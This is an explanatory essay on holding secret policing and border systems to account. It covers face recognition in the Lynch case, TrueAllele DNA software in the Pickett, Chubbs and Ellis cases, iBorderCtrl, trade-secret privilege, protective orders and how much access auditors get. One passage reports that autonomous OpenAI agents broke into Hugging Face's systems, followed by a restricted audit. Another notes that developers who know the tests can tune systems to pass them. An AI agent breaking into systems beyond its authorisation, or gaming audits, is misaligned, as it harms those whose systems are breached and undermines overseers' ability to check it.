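# Accountability for secret AI systems in policing and border control

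## What is kept secret and what accountability means

Police forces and border agencies use software to link people to crimes and to decide which travellers to check more closely. Some programs estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Others search a database of photographs for a face, or sort visa applicants by risk. The people affected often cannot examine these systems because a company owns the method, the agency keeps it secret, or nobody tells them a system was used. Lawyers, computer scientists and oversight officials disagree about who should check the systems instead and how much that person needs to see.

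Willie Lynch's case is a fairly ordinary example. In September 2015, two undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself "Midnight", and one of them photographed him while pretending to take a phone call. A crime analyst ran one of the pictures through a face recognition system, which returned several booking photographs, none with more than "one star" of confidence. According to the *Lynch v. Florida amicus brief* (2019), which the American Civil Liberties Union and allied groups filed in support of Lynch, the analyst did not know how many stars were possible and sent the detectives only the first photograph, Lynch's, with his criminal history. The defence learned of the search eight days before the final pretrial hearing. Lynch argued that the police had the wrong man, but the detectives testified that they recognised him.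 The jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to eight years. The Florida District Court of Appeal affirmed the conviction in *Lynch v. State* (2018). According to *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* (Goldberg, 2021), the judges faulted Lynch for not showing that the other people in the search results resembled him, although the state had refused to let him see their photographs.

### Four kinds of secrecy

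Talk of "secret algorithms" tends to run together four things that have different owners and different remedies.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it confidential. The owner is usually the vendor, which wants to keep the information from competitors. The standard example is TrueAllele, a DNA program from the company Cybergenetics. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that crime labs using TrueAllele do not get its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a running program is built. When the defendant in *California v. Johnson* asked for that code, prosecutors and the manufacturer argued that the commercial interest in secrecy should prevail, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

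Operational secrecy is an agency's refusal to reveal its methods on the ground that disclosure would help people evade them. A border agency might argue, for example, that it cannot tell travellers which answers raise their scores because the travellers who ask could use that information to lower them.

Formal classification is the strictest form of operational secrecy. An official with legal authority marks information as secret, and anyone who passes it to a person without clearance may be committing a crime. In the United States this power belongs to the federal government, so a city police department that declines to discuss its face recognition system usually can't cite classification as the reason. A judge then has more freedom to weigh the department's reasons against a defendant's need for the information.

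Police can keep their use of a system secret without offering any legal justification. A vendor that claims a trade secret must defend the claim before a judge, who may reject it. But when police use a result only as an investigative lead, to find a suspect and not as evidence at trial, the defendant may never learn that there was anything to ask for. Most of Lynch's trouble was of this kind, since no trade-secret claim kept the other photographs from him.

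A single system can involve all four, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A court order that stops the defence from sharing source code can reassure a vendor, but it does little for an agency that wants to hide the method from the defendant, and it cannot help someone who never finds out that software picked them.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not be imposed, but they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. This definition can be tested, and it is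 narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good conduct.

A police force that posted its source code online but answered no questions about it would be transparent but not accountable. The actor held to account must be a person or an institution, because software cannot justify itself to anybody. Finding the right actor can be hard, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In Lynch's case, one sheriff's office operated the face recognition system, an analyst at another sheriff's office chose the photograph, detectives acted on it, and prosecutors withheld the other photographs.

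In a secret audit, inspectors with security clearance might spend a month examining a border agency's risk-scoring system, question the agency's staff, and write a report that only the agency and its minister may read. The agency is the actor and the inspectors are the forum. The agency has to explain itself, and the inspectors can question and judge it. If they can also order the agency to switch the system off, the audit meets every part of the definition, even though the public learns nothing.

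Secret inspection is harder to call accountability if the inspectors can only recommend changes. Bovens accepts that a forum may leave consequences to somebody else. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on a parliament to press the minister. But members of parliament cannot press a minister over a report that none of them has read. Unless a committee with clearance acts for the full chamber, secrecy removes the consequences as well as the publicity, and the inspectors' findings are only advice.

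In the 2006 paper, Bovens requires *public* accountability to be open in principle to everyone, with no account given behind closed doors. The shorter journal version, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, keeps the same seven-part test but drops the openness requirement. A secret audit with real powers can therefore count as accountability without counting as public accountability. The distinction matters because a traveller whom the system flagged gets nothing from the audit that she could use to contest the decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether the inspection was thorough.

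Restrictions short of full secrecy can also weaken an audit. After autonomous agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers had to work from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

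### Levels of access

Whether a forum can ask good questions depends on what its examiners get to see. The levels below run roughly from least to most.

| What the examiner gets | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the result in one case, or records of past results | Whether a result fits the other evidence; how often the system erred, if the true answers are known | How the result would change with a different input |
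| The running program | Error rates on samples whose true answer is known; the effect of changing one input or setting | Failures on inputs that nobody tried, and the causes of failures |
| Documents and bug records | What the developers intended, what they tested, which faults they found | Faults that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Source code | Whether the program does what the documents describe, including in rare situations | In a machine-learning system, most of what determines a result |
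| Model weights and training data | How the system computes a result inside, which inputs would make it fail, and whom the training data left out | What officers do with the result |

Lynch did not fully reach the level of access in the first row, because he saw only one of several candidates. Defendants in DNA cases often get further. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Anderson* (2026), a federal appeal over TrueAllele, the defence could use a computer running the program and had a log of code changes, but did not have the code.

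Researchers usually group levels of access to an AI system into "black-box" access, where an examiner can only enter inputs and check outputs, and "white-box" access to the system's internals, but they define these categories differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts source code, documentation and training data in a separate "outside-the-box" category, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. A claim that an auditor had "full access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor could examine.

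Researchers disagree about how much the deeper levels of access add. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum, partly because test results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the examiner tests the version and settings the agency uses. Casper and colleagues reply that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so an examiner who sees only outputs will miss unusual failures, and that developers who know the tests can adjust the system to pass them. They also point out that an examiner with access to the internals can search systematically for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing.

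Goyal and colleagues tested this by training simulated auditors and varying what each one received. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data and between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. These classifiers had only five input features and were far simpler than a system that searches a national face database. Still, it makes sense that an examiner mostly needs more answers unless they suspect someone is doctoring them, in which case they need to see the internals.

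Vendors have a reason to resist each increase in access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that greater access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the product. In the AI industry, outside evaluators have so far rarely if ever received the deepest access, to training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Three families of system

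Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a given person. Examples include TrueAllele, its competitor STRmix, and FST, which New York City's medical examiner used before switching to STRmix. Forensic labs measure DNA at a set of standard locations. At each one, a person normally has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Three or more alleles at a location suggest that more than one person left DNA, and someone then has to work out which alleles belong together. The programs use statistical equations written by people, and an analyst sets some of the inputs, such as the assumed number of contributors.

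Face recognition converts a photograph into a numerical "faceprint" and ranks the faceprints in a database by similarity. Current systems use machine learning. Developers train a neural network on very large numbers of photographs, which sets the millions of numbers, called weights, that determine which faces count as alike. A human then picks from a list of candidates, which may not include the right person. Goldberg cites an FBI figure from 2016, when the bureau's system placed the correct person among fifty candidates 86% of the time. Current algorithms do much better, but an analyst given a ranked list may still be tempted to find a match in it.

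Police policies commonly treat a facial recognition match as an investigative lead only, but police do not always follow that rule. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit proceed against a detective accused of relying on a match alone. The system in Lynch's case belonged to the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, who is now a defendant in another suit over an alleged false match, the *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). The arrest in the Dillon case is one of more than a dozen in recent years linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

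Systems that score the risk of travellers and visa applicants are the most mixed category. They can consist of rules that officials wrote by hand or models that learn patterns from past decisions, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Until August 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that marked each visa application red, amber or green, partly based on nationality. It dropped the tool when campaigners went to court. The European Union's 2018 regulation on travel authorisation provides for an algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators built from details such as age range, nationality and occupation.

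The best-documented disputes, those over DNA, concern software that is not machine learning. They still hold lessons for AI because they also involve a private vendor, a result that no human can check by hand, and a defendant whom the court asks to trust tests that other people ran. The comparison has two limits. Reading a DNA program's source code can reveal its whole method, but a neural network's source code leaves out the weights, which determine most of its behaviour. A lab can also test DNA software on mixtures from known people, whereas no one can find out whether a refused visa applicant would have overstayed.

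### The likelihood ratio

DNA programs report results as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

Suppose a knife carries DNA from two people, and one of them is its owner. At one location the lab finds alleles 12, 14 and 16. The owner has 12 and 14, so the other person must have left the 16. The suspect has 14 and 16. If the suspect is the second person, and the measurement is perfect, the probability of finding exactly these three alleles is 1. If the second person is a stranger, that stranger must have one of three pairs: 16 and 16, 12 and 16, or 14 and 16. Let allele 12 make up 10% of the alleles in the population, allele 14 20%, and allele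 16 10%. The three pairs then have these probabilities, with the mixed pairs doubled because either parent could have supplied either allele:

(0.1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.07

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14, which is weak evidence. But labs test many locations and, if the locations are independent, multiply the ratios together. Ten locations like this one would give about 350 billion, which is how a program arrives at figures like the 11.5 trillion in the Third Circuit case.

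In real samples, some alleles go undetected, noise can look like an allele, and nobody knows for certain how many people touched the object. The software replaces the 1 in the example with a probability that depends on how its developers modelled those problems, and defence experts want to inspect that modelling.

A ratio of 1,000 is also easy to misread as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. If 10,000 people could equally well have left it, about ten of the others would fit the evidence too, and the probability that the suspect left it is only about 9%. A stronger conclusion would need other evidence.

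### Five views

There are five main views on how independent scrutiny can work when a system is secret. One is that agencies should publish the system, including its code, so that anybody can look for faults. Defence lawyers often ask for less: that their own experts examine the system under a protective order, which is a court order that lets named people see confidential material if they do not share it. Vendors and a number of American courts hold that testing the system on samples with known answers is enough, without examining the software itself. When the state wants to hide its own methods, others propose using inspectors with security clearance, who would see everything but report in full only to people with the same clearance. A more technical proposal is for the agency or vendor to prove particular facts about a system, such as which version produced a result, without revealing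 the system itself.

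## The case for making the systems public

Advocates of publication would bar agencies from using a system against people unless anyone may examine it. Vendors usually resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, so the case for publication starts by challenging those claims. If a company may withhold its method from a person on trial, it is hard to argue that it must disclose the method to everyone else.

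### The argument against a trade-secret privilege

In her 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege lets its holder withhold relevant evidence altogether, as lawyers may withhold what their clients tell them. At least 21 American states have written a trade-secret privilege into their evidence rules, and courts in many others recognise one. Software vendors have used it to resist subpoenas even when the defence offered to keep the material confidential.

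Wexler's argument depends on the purpose of trade-secret law, which is to protect a business from competitors who obtain its information dishonestly. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) point out in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* that a rival who works out the secret independently, or by taking the product apart, breaks no law. Defence lawyers are not rivals, and "Cross-examination is not misappropriation," as Wexler wrote in a 2021 Brookings commentary, *It's time to end the trade secret evidentiary privilege*. An evidentiary privilege therefore protects a vendor more strongly against a defendant than trade-secret law protects it against another company.

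She also thinks privilege is no better a reason for withholding the code. Courts protect conversations with lawyers because clients would otherwise stop being frank, but a company that sells software to crime labs has a reason to develop it whether or not a defendant's expert can read the code.

Judges often treat the trade secret privilege as settled law, though it has little history behind it. Samuelson's Jotwell review, *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (2017), summarises Wexler's archival research. Courts at first recognised no such privilege, and when they began to consider commercial secrets, they wanted to protect witnesses from incriminating themselves. The judge Learned Hand opposed a privilege even in civil lawsuits because he cared more about finding the truth. The legal journalist Jason Tashea, in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, calls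 its use in criminal cases largely a twenty-first-century phenomenon. This history does not settle whether the privilege is wrong, since a new rule can be sensible, but where judges created the privilege, they can abandon it without waiting for a legislature.

Martell Chubbs's case illustrates the harm. Prosecutors in California charged him with a decades-old murder, relying mainly on a TrueAllele result. The trial judge agreed that his lawyers could see the source code under a protective order, but the developer refused to share it. An appeals court sided with the developer, holding that Chubbs needed to make "a particularized showing" that the code was necessary to his defence, when ordinarily he would have needed only a good reason for asking. He could not easily point to a particular flaw in code he had never seen. In 2016 he pleaded no contest and was sentenced to seven years and eight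 months.

This burden weighs more heavily on criminal defendants than on companies suing each other, because criminal defendants can generally demand less evidence before trial. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, Wexler notes that civil and criminal cases differ greatly in this respect, so the same privilege has different effects in each.

Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that some of the information companies withhold as trade secrets does not qualify as such. A judge who accepts the label without examining the information cannot tell whether it is justified.

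Wexler's remaining premise is that vendors do not need the privilege because a protective order is enough. Judges already use such orders for witnesses' medical records. One concern is that the defence will hire outside experts who may work in the same field as the vendor, which Representative Mark Takano, who has sponsored legislation on the subject, acknowledged in Governing's *Courtroom Algorithms Must Have Transparent Decision Making*. Wexler replied that courts already use protective orders for trade secrets in civil cases, where the other side is often a competitor. If the orders are good enough there, it is hard to see why they would fail in a murder trial.

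These premises are persuasive, but they only justify disclosing the system to the defence, and Wexler does not ask for more. In her testimony to the US Senate, Wexler (2024, *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler*) asked for disclosure under protective orders and for audits by researchers with no stake in the outcome. She called the audits "far more modest and practical" than requiring open-source software. Anyone who wants full publication therefore has to show that developers can manage without secrecy and that the public has its own claim to disclosure.

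### Whether developers need secrecy

Pennsylvania's Superior Court refused a defendant TrueAllele's code in 2012 partly because it thought nobody could sell a program that was available for free. In *Innovating Criminal Justice*, Natalie Ram (2018) replies that secrecy is only one of several ways to reward an inventor. A government can pay for research in advance through grants. It can also reward a successful product with a prize or with regulatory exclusivity, a period when the regulator keeps rivals off the market. Tax breaks can support both the research and the product.

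Unlike trade secrecy, most of these rewards can come with a duty to disclose the source code to everyone, not only to people bound by a protective order. Criminal justice is also an unusually easy place to try them, because the government is the main customer as well as a funder of research. Ram concludes that judges can order disclosure without waiting for new laws. If developers then turn out to need more money, agencies can change what they pay. Taxpayers would have to pay for whatever incentive secrecy now provides, but they would get a program that outsiders can check.

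Siems and colleagues add a reason to doubt that developers would lose much by publishing their code. Crime labs want software whose results judges will admit, and judges tend to admit programs that other judges have admitted before. A company that copied TrueAllele's code would still lack TrueAllele's record in court, so early developers have an advantage that does not depend on secrecy. Developers would also keep the copyright in published code, so they could let others inspect it without letting them use it freely.

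They also argue that secrecy makes the market work worse. Police and crime labs buy the software on society's behalf, but their success is measured by the crimes they solve, and they benefit only indirectly from avoiding wrongful convictions. They may therefore put too little pressure on vendors to find errors. Defence scrutiny is supposed to correct for this, but it cannot if nobody outside the company understands the program.

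Siems and colleagues wrote about disclosure under a court's control, so their argument is weaker for publication, which also gives the code to competitors. Past court rulings give the vendor of a DNA program a head start that protects it reasonably well. They would do less for a face recognition company that also sells to airports and phone makers, because those customers' choices do not depend on what judges admit. Siems and colleagues treat products with mainly private customers separately for this reason. The argument is strongest for software that only the state buys.

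### The public's own right of access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU of Pennsylvania made the fullest argument on the public's behalf in a July 2020 brief in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal prosecution that relied on TrueAllele. Part of the brief concerns the defendant's rights. The rest is based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and, by extension, the public's ability to learn what happens in court.

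In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the public has a constitutional right to attend criminal trials. Later decisions extended the right to other proceedings and records if they have traditionally been open and if openness helps them work well. Several appeals courts have applied it to documents that the parties submit, such as trial exhibits. The two groups argue that a program that produces the prosecution's main evidence is essential to the trial, so its source code or test reports should also be open once they enter the record. A judge could still close them, but only after making specific findings that secrecy is essential to a higher interest, and could close no more than necessary. The groups doubt that one company's commercial interest would ever be enough.

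The groups' best analogy comes from California, where prison officials wanted to let witnesses see only part of an execution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the public could watch from the moment guards bring the prisoner into the chamber. Otherwise, people would have had to rely on the officials' account of anything that went wrong before witnesses were allowed to watch. The groups argue that a jury and public who see only a program's final number are in the same position.

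The public's right matters because a defendant might accept a protective order, or plead guilty, as Chubbs in effect did, and the same program would go on producing evidence against others. Defence lawyers also have little money and time. Academics reading published code are under less pressure and can compare cases in a way that no single defence team can. If one expert finds a fault under a strict protective order, lawyers in the next county may never hear of it. Similarly, according to Tashea, the National Academies of Sciences said of DNA technology in 1992 that protective orders should not cover scientific information used in a case.

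The argument also has older support. Kapczynski (2022), a law professor at Yale, describes largely forgotten Supreme Court cases in which the justices rejected trade-secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know, even though courts at the time were otherwise very protective of business.

However, the right applies to material that the parties use in litigation, and generally not to what they only exchange beforehand. If a defence expert reads the source code, finds nothing, and the lawyers never file it, the public gets no access. Some courts also apply the test to each document separately, which makes it harder to satisfy. The right does not help when police use a result only as an investigative lead. Willie Lynch's trial depended on the detectives' testimony, so there might have been no exhibit about the software for anyone to read.

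### iBorderCtrl

Most people who deal with border systems never reach a criminal trial, so a right of access to courts is of little use to them. Their main tool is the law on access to official documents, and the best test of that law so far concerned iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector. The European Union gave the project about €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019. Before their trip, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, and software would check their facial movements for signs of lying. The project's partners tested it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. When a journalist from The Intercept tried it at the Hungarian border in 2019, the software classified four of her sixteen honest answers as false.

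Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later sat in the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents in November 2018. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, withheld almost all of them because it said disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. EU law allows refusal on this ground unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and Breyer sued.

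The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, gave Breyer a partial victory in *Breyer v REA* in December 2021. The agency had to release ethical and legal assessments where they dealt with technologies such as automated lie detection in general. It also had to answer the part of his request about how the project won approval, which it had ignored. But it could withhold the technical details and the assessments of iBorderCtrl itself, including whether the system was lawful and what ethical risks it carried. The judges accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether to fund such technology, but they thought the results the partners had to publish would be enough for that debate. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

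For advocates of publication, this is close to the worst place to draw the line, because a citizen may read what lawyers thought about lie detectors in general but not what they thought about the one her taxes paid for. The agency won by citing commercial interests, as vendors do in American courts, rather than border security. The ruling's reach is uncertain because iBorderCtrl was a research project that no country had adopted for routine use. A court might give the public interest more weight if the software were already sending real travellers to be questioned.

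### Proposals

The most direct proposal is an open-source requirement, under which agencies could use only software whose code anyone may read. A 2019 Idaho law does something similar for programs that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. It requires these programs to be transparent, and Siems and colleagues note that it stops their builders from using trade secrets to block a party's requests for evidence. A DNA program's code can also be made public. The code for New York City's FST went online after a federal judge unsealed it in 2017, though by then the city had stopped using the program.

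Agencies could also require openness through their contracts, without a new statute. The makers of "stingrays", devices that locate a mobile phone by imitating a phone mast, had police and prosecutors sign agreements that hid the technology from defendants and even from judges. Ram reports that the manufacturer Harris enlisted the federal government's help in concealing that the devices existed. A procurement rule could forbid agencies to sign such clauses. It could also require vendors to waive trade-secret claims in criminal cases, publish their tests, and license the software to independent researchers. When Wexler and her Berkeley colleagues tried to buy a research licence for TrueAllele in 2021, its maker, Cybergenetics, replied that it did not provide them, although its representatives had for years told courts that the program was peer-reviewed. A small police department may lack the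 bargaining power to insist on these terms, so Wexler proposes making audit access a condition of federal grants.

The best-known legislative proposal in the United States is the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Takano introduced in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2024. The latest text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024), would do the following:

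- abolish the trade-secret privilege in federal criminal proceedings
- give defendants the source code and a working copy of the version used in their case, along with earlier versions and a record of bugs
- have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, test each program on realistic samples, including contaminated ones, and publish the results
- make results inadmissible unless the program has gone through that testing and its developers have waived legal claims against defence teams for examining it

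The bill would give the code only to the defendant and give the public test results and documentation, so it is much closer to Wexler's position than to an open-source rule. It defines forensic software broadly. *Black Box Algorithms' Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (2024), a statement from Takano's office, mentions faces in crime-scene photographs as well as DNA. A defendant in Lynch's position could have argued that the bill entitled him to the full search results. The bill would not help a traveller who was picked out by software for questioning but never prosecuted.

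The bill has never come close to passing. The 2021 version died in committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists the 2024 version as defunct. There is probably no live bill now, since the archive Capitol Releases lists no press release from Takano's office about a new version between June 2025 and June 2026.

### Objections and replies

Vendors may withdraw their systems rather than make them public, and defendants would be among those harmed. Ram acknowledges that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which criticised DNA analysis programs for a lack of independent testing, still called them a major improvement on analysts' subjective judgement. Advocates reply that a company that builds a product to help convict people should expect questions about it, and that an agency can choose another tool. Switching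 is realistic for DNA analysis, because several programs compete and at least one, EuroForMix, is already open source. It is less realistic for face recognition, where a police force might have to accept a weaker open system that could produce more false matches. The advocates' reply is strongest where a good alternative exists, and Ram suggests that public money could create one.

Publication is also more than a fair trial requires. Wexler's own proposals imply this, since a defendant whose expert has examined the code under a protective order has had a chance to challenge it. The argument for public access is about faults that affect many cases and that no single defence team has time to find. Someone who accepts that concern might still prefer the bill's compromise, in which the public sees the test results and defendants see the code. How much publication would add depends on whether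 reading the code finds errors that testing misses.

A police watchlist would be useless if the people on it could look themselves up, and the law forbids officials to publish a classified tool. Advocates can reply that an agency could keep the list secret and still publish how its software compares a face with the list, what score triggers an alert and how often alerts are wrong. If the method itself must stay secret, they return to their original condition, that the prosecution do without the result. In the 2025 article *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler objects that police can now rely on the results of secret methods while withholding from the defence how those methods work.

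That answer depends on a judge who can exclude the evidence. A border officer can search a traveller's bag because of a secret score without a judge's permission, and there may be no later hearing at which anyone could exclude the score. Parliament could still ban the tool, but if a government is determined to keep using a secret one, the "open or not used" rule gives the traveller no way to make it publish the tool or stop using it.

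## The case for showing the system to the defence under a court order

Defence lawyers usually ask for access to the system under a protective order, which is narrower than publication. The order should let someone with a reason to look for faults examine the system without revealing anything to the vendor's competitors.

### How a protective order works

California's evidence code sets out the steps, and *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal's decision in Martell Chubbs's case, quotes them at length. The vendor files a motion with a sworn statement that identifies the secret without revealing it. The other parties may object, and the judge can hear the argument in private. If the judge grants the order, the lawyers on both sides and their staff may see the material. The defendant may see it only with a lawyer present or at the lawyer's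 office.

Everyone else needs the judge's permission to see the trade secret, including the defence's expert, who is often the only person on the defence side who can read the code. The lawyer submits the expert's name and employment history under seal. The judge must turn down an expert who has a financial stake in a competitor, unless no other expert is available, and may require the expert to sign the order. Anything that reveals the secret stays out of the public file. At trial the judge can close the courtroom while witnesses discuss it, provided the defendant still gets a fair trial, and must later release a redacted transcript. The statute calls the owner of the secret "the victim", so its drafters were probably thinking of trials for stealing trade secrets.

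These rules leave open the practical terms, such as where the expert works and whether the program will run. The best record of a fight over those terms is in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which the prosecution relied partly on TrueAllele. Cybergenetics and the defence each proposed an agreement:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
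|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever and whenever the company chose, with a company representative watching and cameras recording | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Tools | No phone, tablet, storage device or internet, and no way to run the code | Any software the expert needed |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and handed to the company afterwards | Typed notes, with excerpts and screenshots of relevant lines for the expert's report |
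| Who could take part | An expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in rival software | Anyone with no commercial or employment interest in rival software who accepted the same terms |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

Cybergenetics' ban on research interests could have excluded academics who work on open-source DNA programs. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's systems engineer, also objected that he could not email the biologists and statisticians whose help he would need. The company later dropped its claim to his notes, and prosecutors offered their own office as the venue. But they kept the pen-and-paper rule and the $1 million penalty, and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of liability insurance.

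Vendors have a reason to be strict about access. In a 2020 Virginia case, Cybergenetics argued that a reviewer who learns how the code works can use that knowledge in another program or sell it, and that courts usually do little more than reimburse legal fees after a breach. But in the same filing, the company said it had made the code available to the defence at a law office near the courthouse. By 2020 the disagreement was often more about the terms of access than about whether the defence could have any.

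An order also controls what the expert may say afterwards. The expert can report the findings to the lawyers and, under seal, to the judge, but usually not to defence teams in other cases.

### Who qualifies for access

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people, killing one of them and hitting a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had run. A conventional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the lab could not interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask but did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

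New Jersey courts had not yet ruled on TrueAllele, so prosecutors asked for a *Frye* hearing, at which a judge decides whether a method is generally accepted by scientists in the relevant field before a jury can hear about it. Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge refused, noting that their expert could view it at the prosecutor's office and take notes.

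The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that when the prosecution relies on an expert who uses novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant may examine the source code and development records under a protective order, if he first shows a "particularized need" for them. Trial judges must consider four factors:

1. **Whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts.** Adams had written a 24-page declaration explaining what he would look for. The judges also cited errors in two other DNA programs, FST and STRmix, and in the breathalyser at issue in an earlier New Jersey case, *State v. Chun*.
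2. **How specific the request is.** Pickett's lawyers had listed the documents they wanted and limited the code to the version used in his case.
3. **How the court can protect the vendor's property.** A protective order would do this.
4. **Anything else particular to the case.** A breathalyser reading can be compared with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. The judges thought that checking how the code was written was the closest substitute.

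The fourth point is partly right, because nobody can say whether 11.5 trillion is the correct number for a given sample. But a lab can measure how often the program implicates people who did not contribute to a mixture.

The ruling covers the source code as well as records of testing, design, bug reports, changes and program requirements. Pickett's lawyers had also asked for the inputs and outputs of TrueAllele's validation studies, every false inclusion those studies had produced, and the outside software libraries the program depends on. These records are useful because someone reviewing 170,000 lines of code needs to know what each part is meant to do and which parts have failed before.

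The judges also used Perlin's own testimony to reject the prosecution's terms. He had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through the code, so permission to read it with pen and paper was of little use. The judges had found no other order with terms as strict as Cybergenetics'. The model order that federal judges in northern California use in patent cases, where billions of dollars can be at stake, has no automatic penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

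The appeal court's published opinion gives New Jersey defendants a rule about access to TrueAllele but no finding on whether it works. The judges said they were not assuming that the program contained errors, and sent the case back for the trial judge to compel disclosure and finish the hearing. Cybergenetics' list of rulings records a motion for reconsideration thirteen days later.

Six years earlier, the California Court of Appeal had applied a similar test to the same program and refused access. Chubbs was accused of murdering a 17-year-old girl in Long Beach in 1977. One lab had found that he matched a DNA profile shared by about one in 10,000 African Americans. Cybergenetics reported that a match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer said that the DNA was the only evidence against him and that she needed the code to find out why the two figures differed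 so much.

The judges wanted to know how seeing the code would answer that question. The defence's expert, Allan Jamieson, had said that access was the only satisfactory way to check the result, but had not explained what he would do with it. The judges thought the published articles, patents and manuals that the defence already had were enough. They also rejected an argument that California's statute entitled a vendor to a protective order but never to withhold a secret entirely. They saw no sense in disclosing a secret, even under seal, to a defendant who had not shown that he needed it.

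The gap between the two figures was weaker evidence of a fault than it looked, because older methods use less of the data. According to Cybergenetics' slides about the case, STRmix gave a ratio of about 25 quadrillion on the same data, and the open-source program EuroForMix gave about 95 quadrillion. TrueAllele's figure was the highest of the nine listed, but a jury would find any of these three figures overwhelming.

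Pickett had better expert support than Chubbs, and he could also point to faults in STRmix and FST, which had not yet been reported when Chubbs lost in January 2015. Earlier disclosures helped to justify the one in New Jersey, and a court that always demands proof of need before ordering disclosure will rarely produce such examples. New Jersey's judges also said that their state "errs on the side of disclosure" when a defendant's rights conflict with a company's.

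*Pickett* is still the minority view. The New Jersey judges counted eighteen courts that had refused access to TrueAllele's code, many of them after the problems with the other programs became public. A California appeal court also refused access to STRmix's software and source code in 2018, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*. In 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Anderson* that prosecutors could use TrueAllele's results without disclosing the code.

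### What an order delivers in practice

Lafon Ellis's case is the best test of what happens after a defendant wins. In December 2019, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania announced that a grand jury had indicted him for illegally possessing a gun and ammunition. The gun had been in a car, and TrueAllele calculated that the DNA mixture on the gun was 21.4 trillion times more probable if Ellis had contributed to it than if he had not. In *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), two computer scientists working for the defence complained that the prosecution, at Perlin's direction, did not want anyone to look inside the program.

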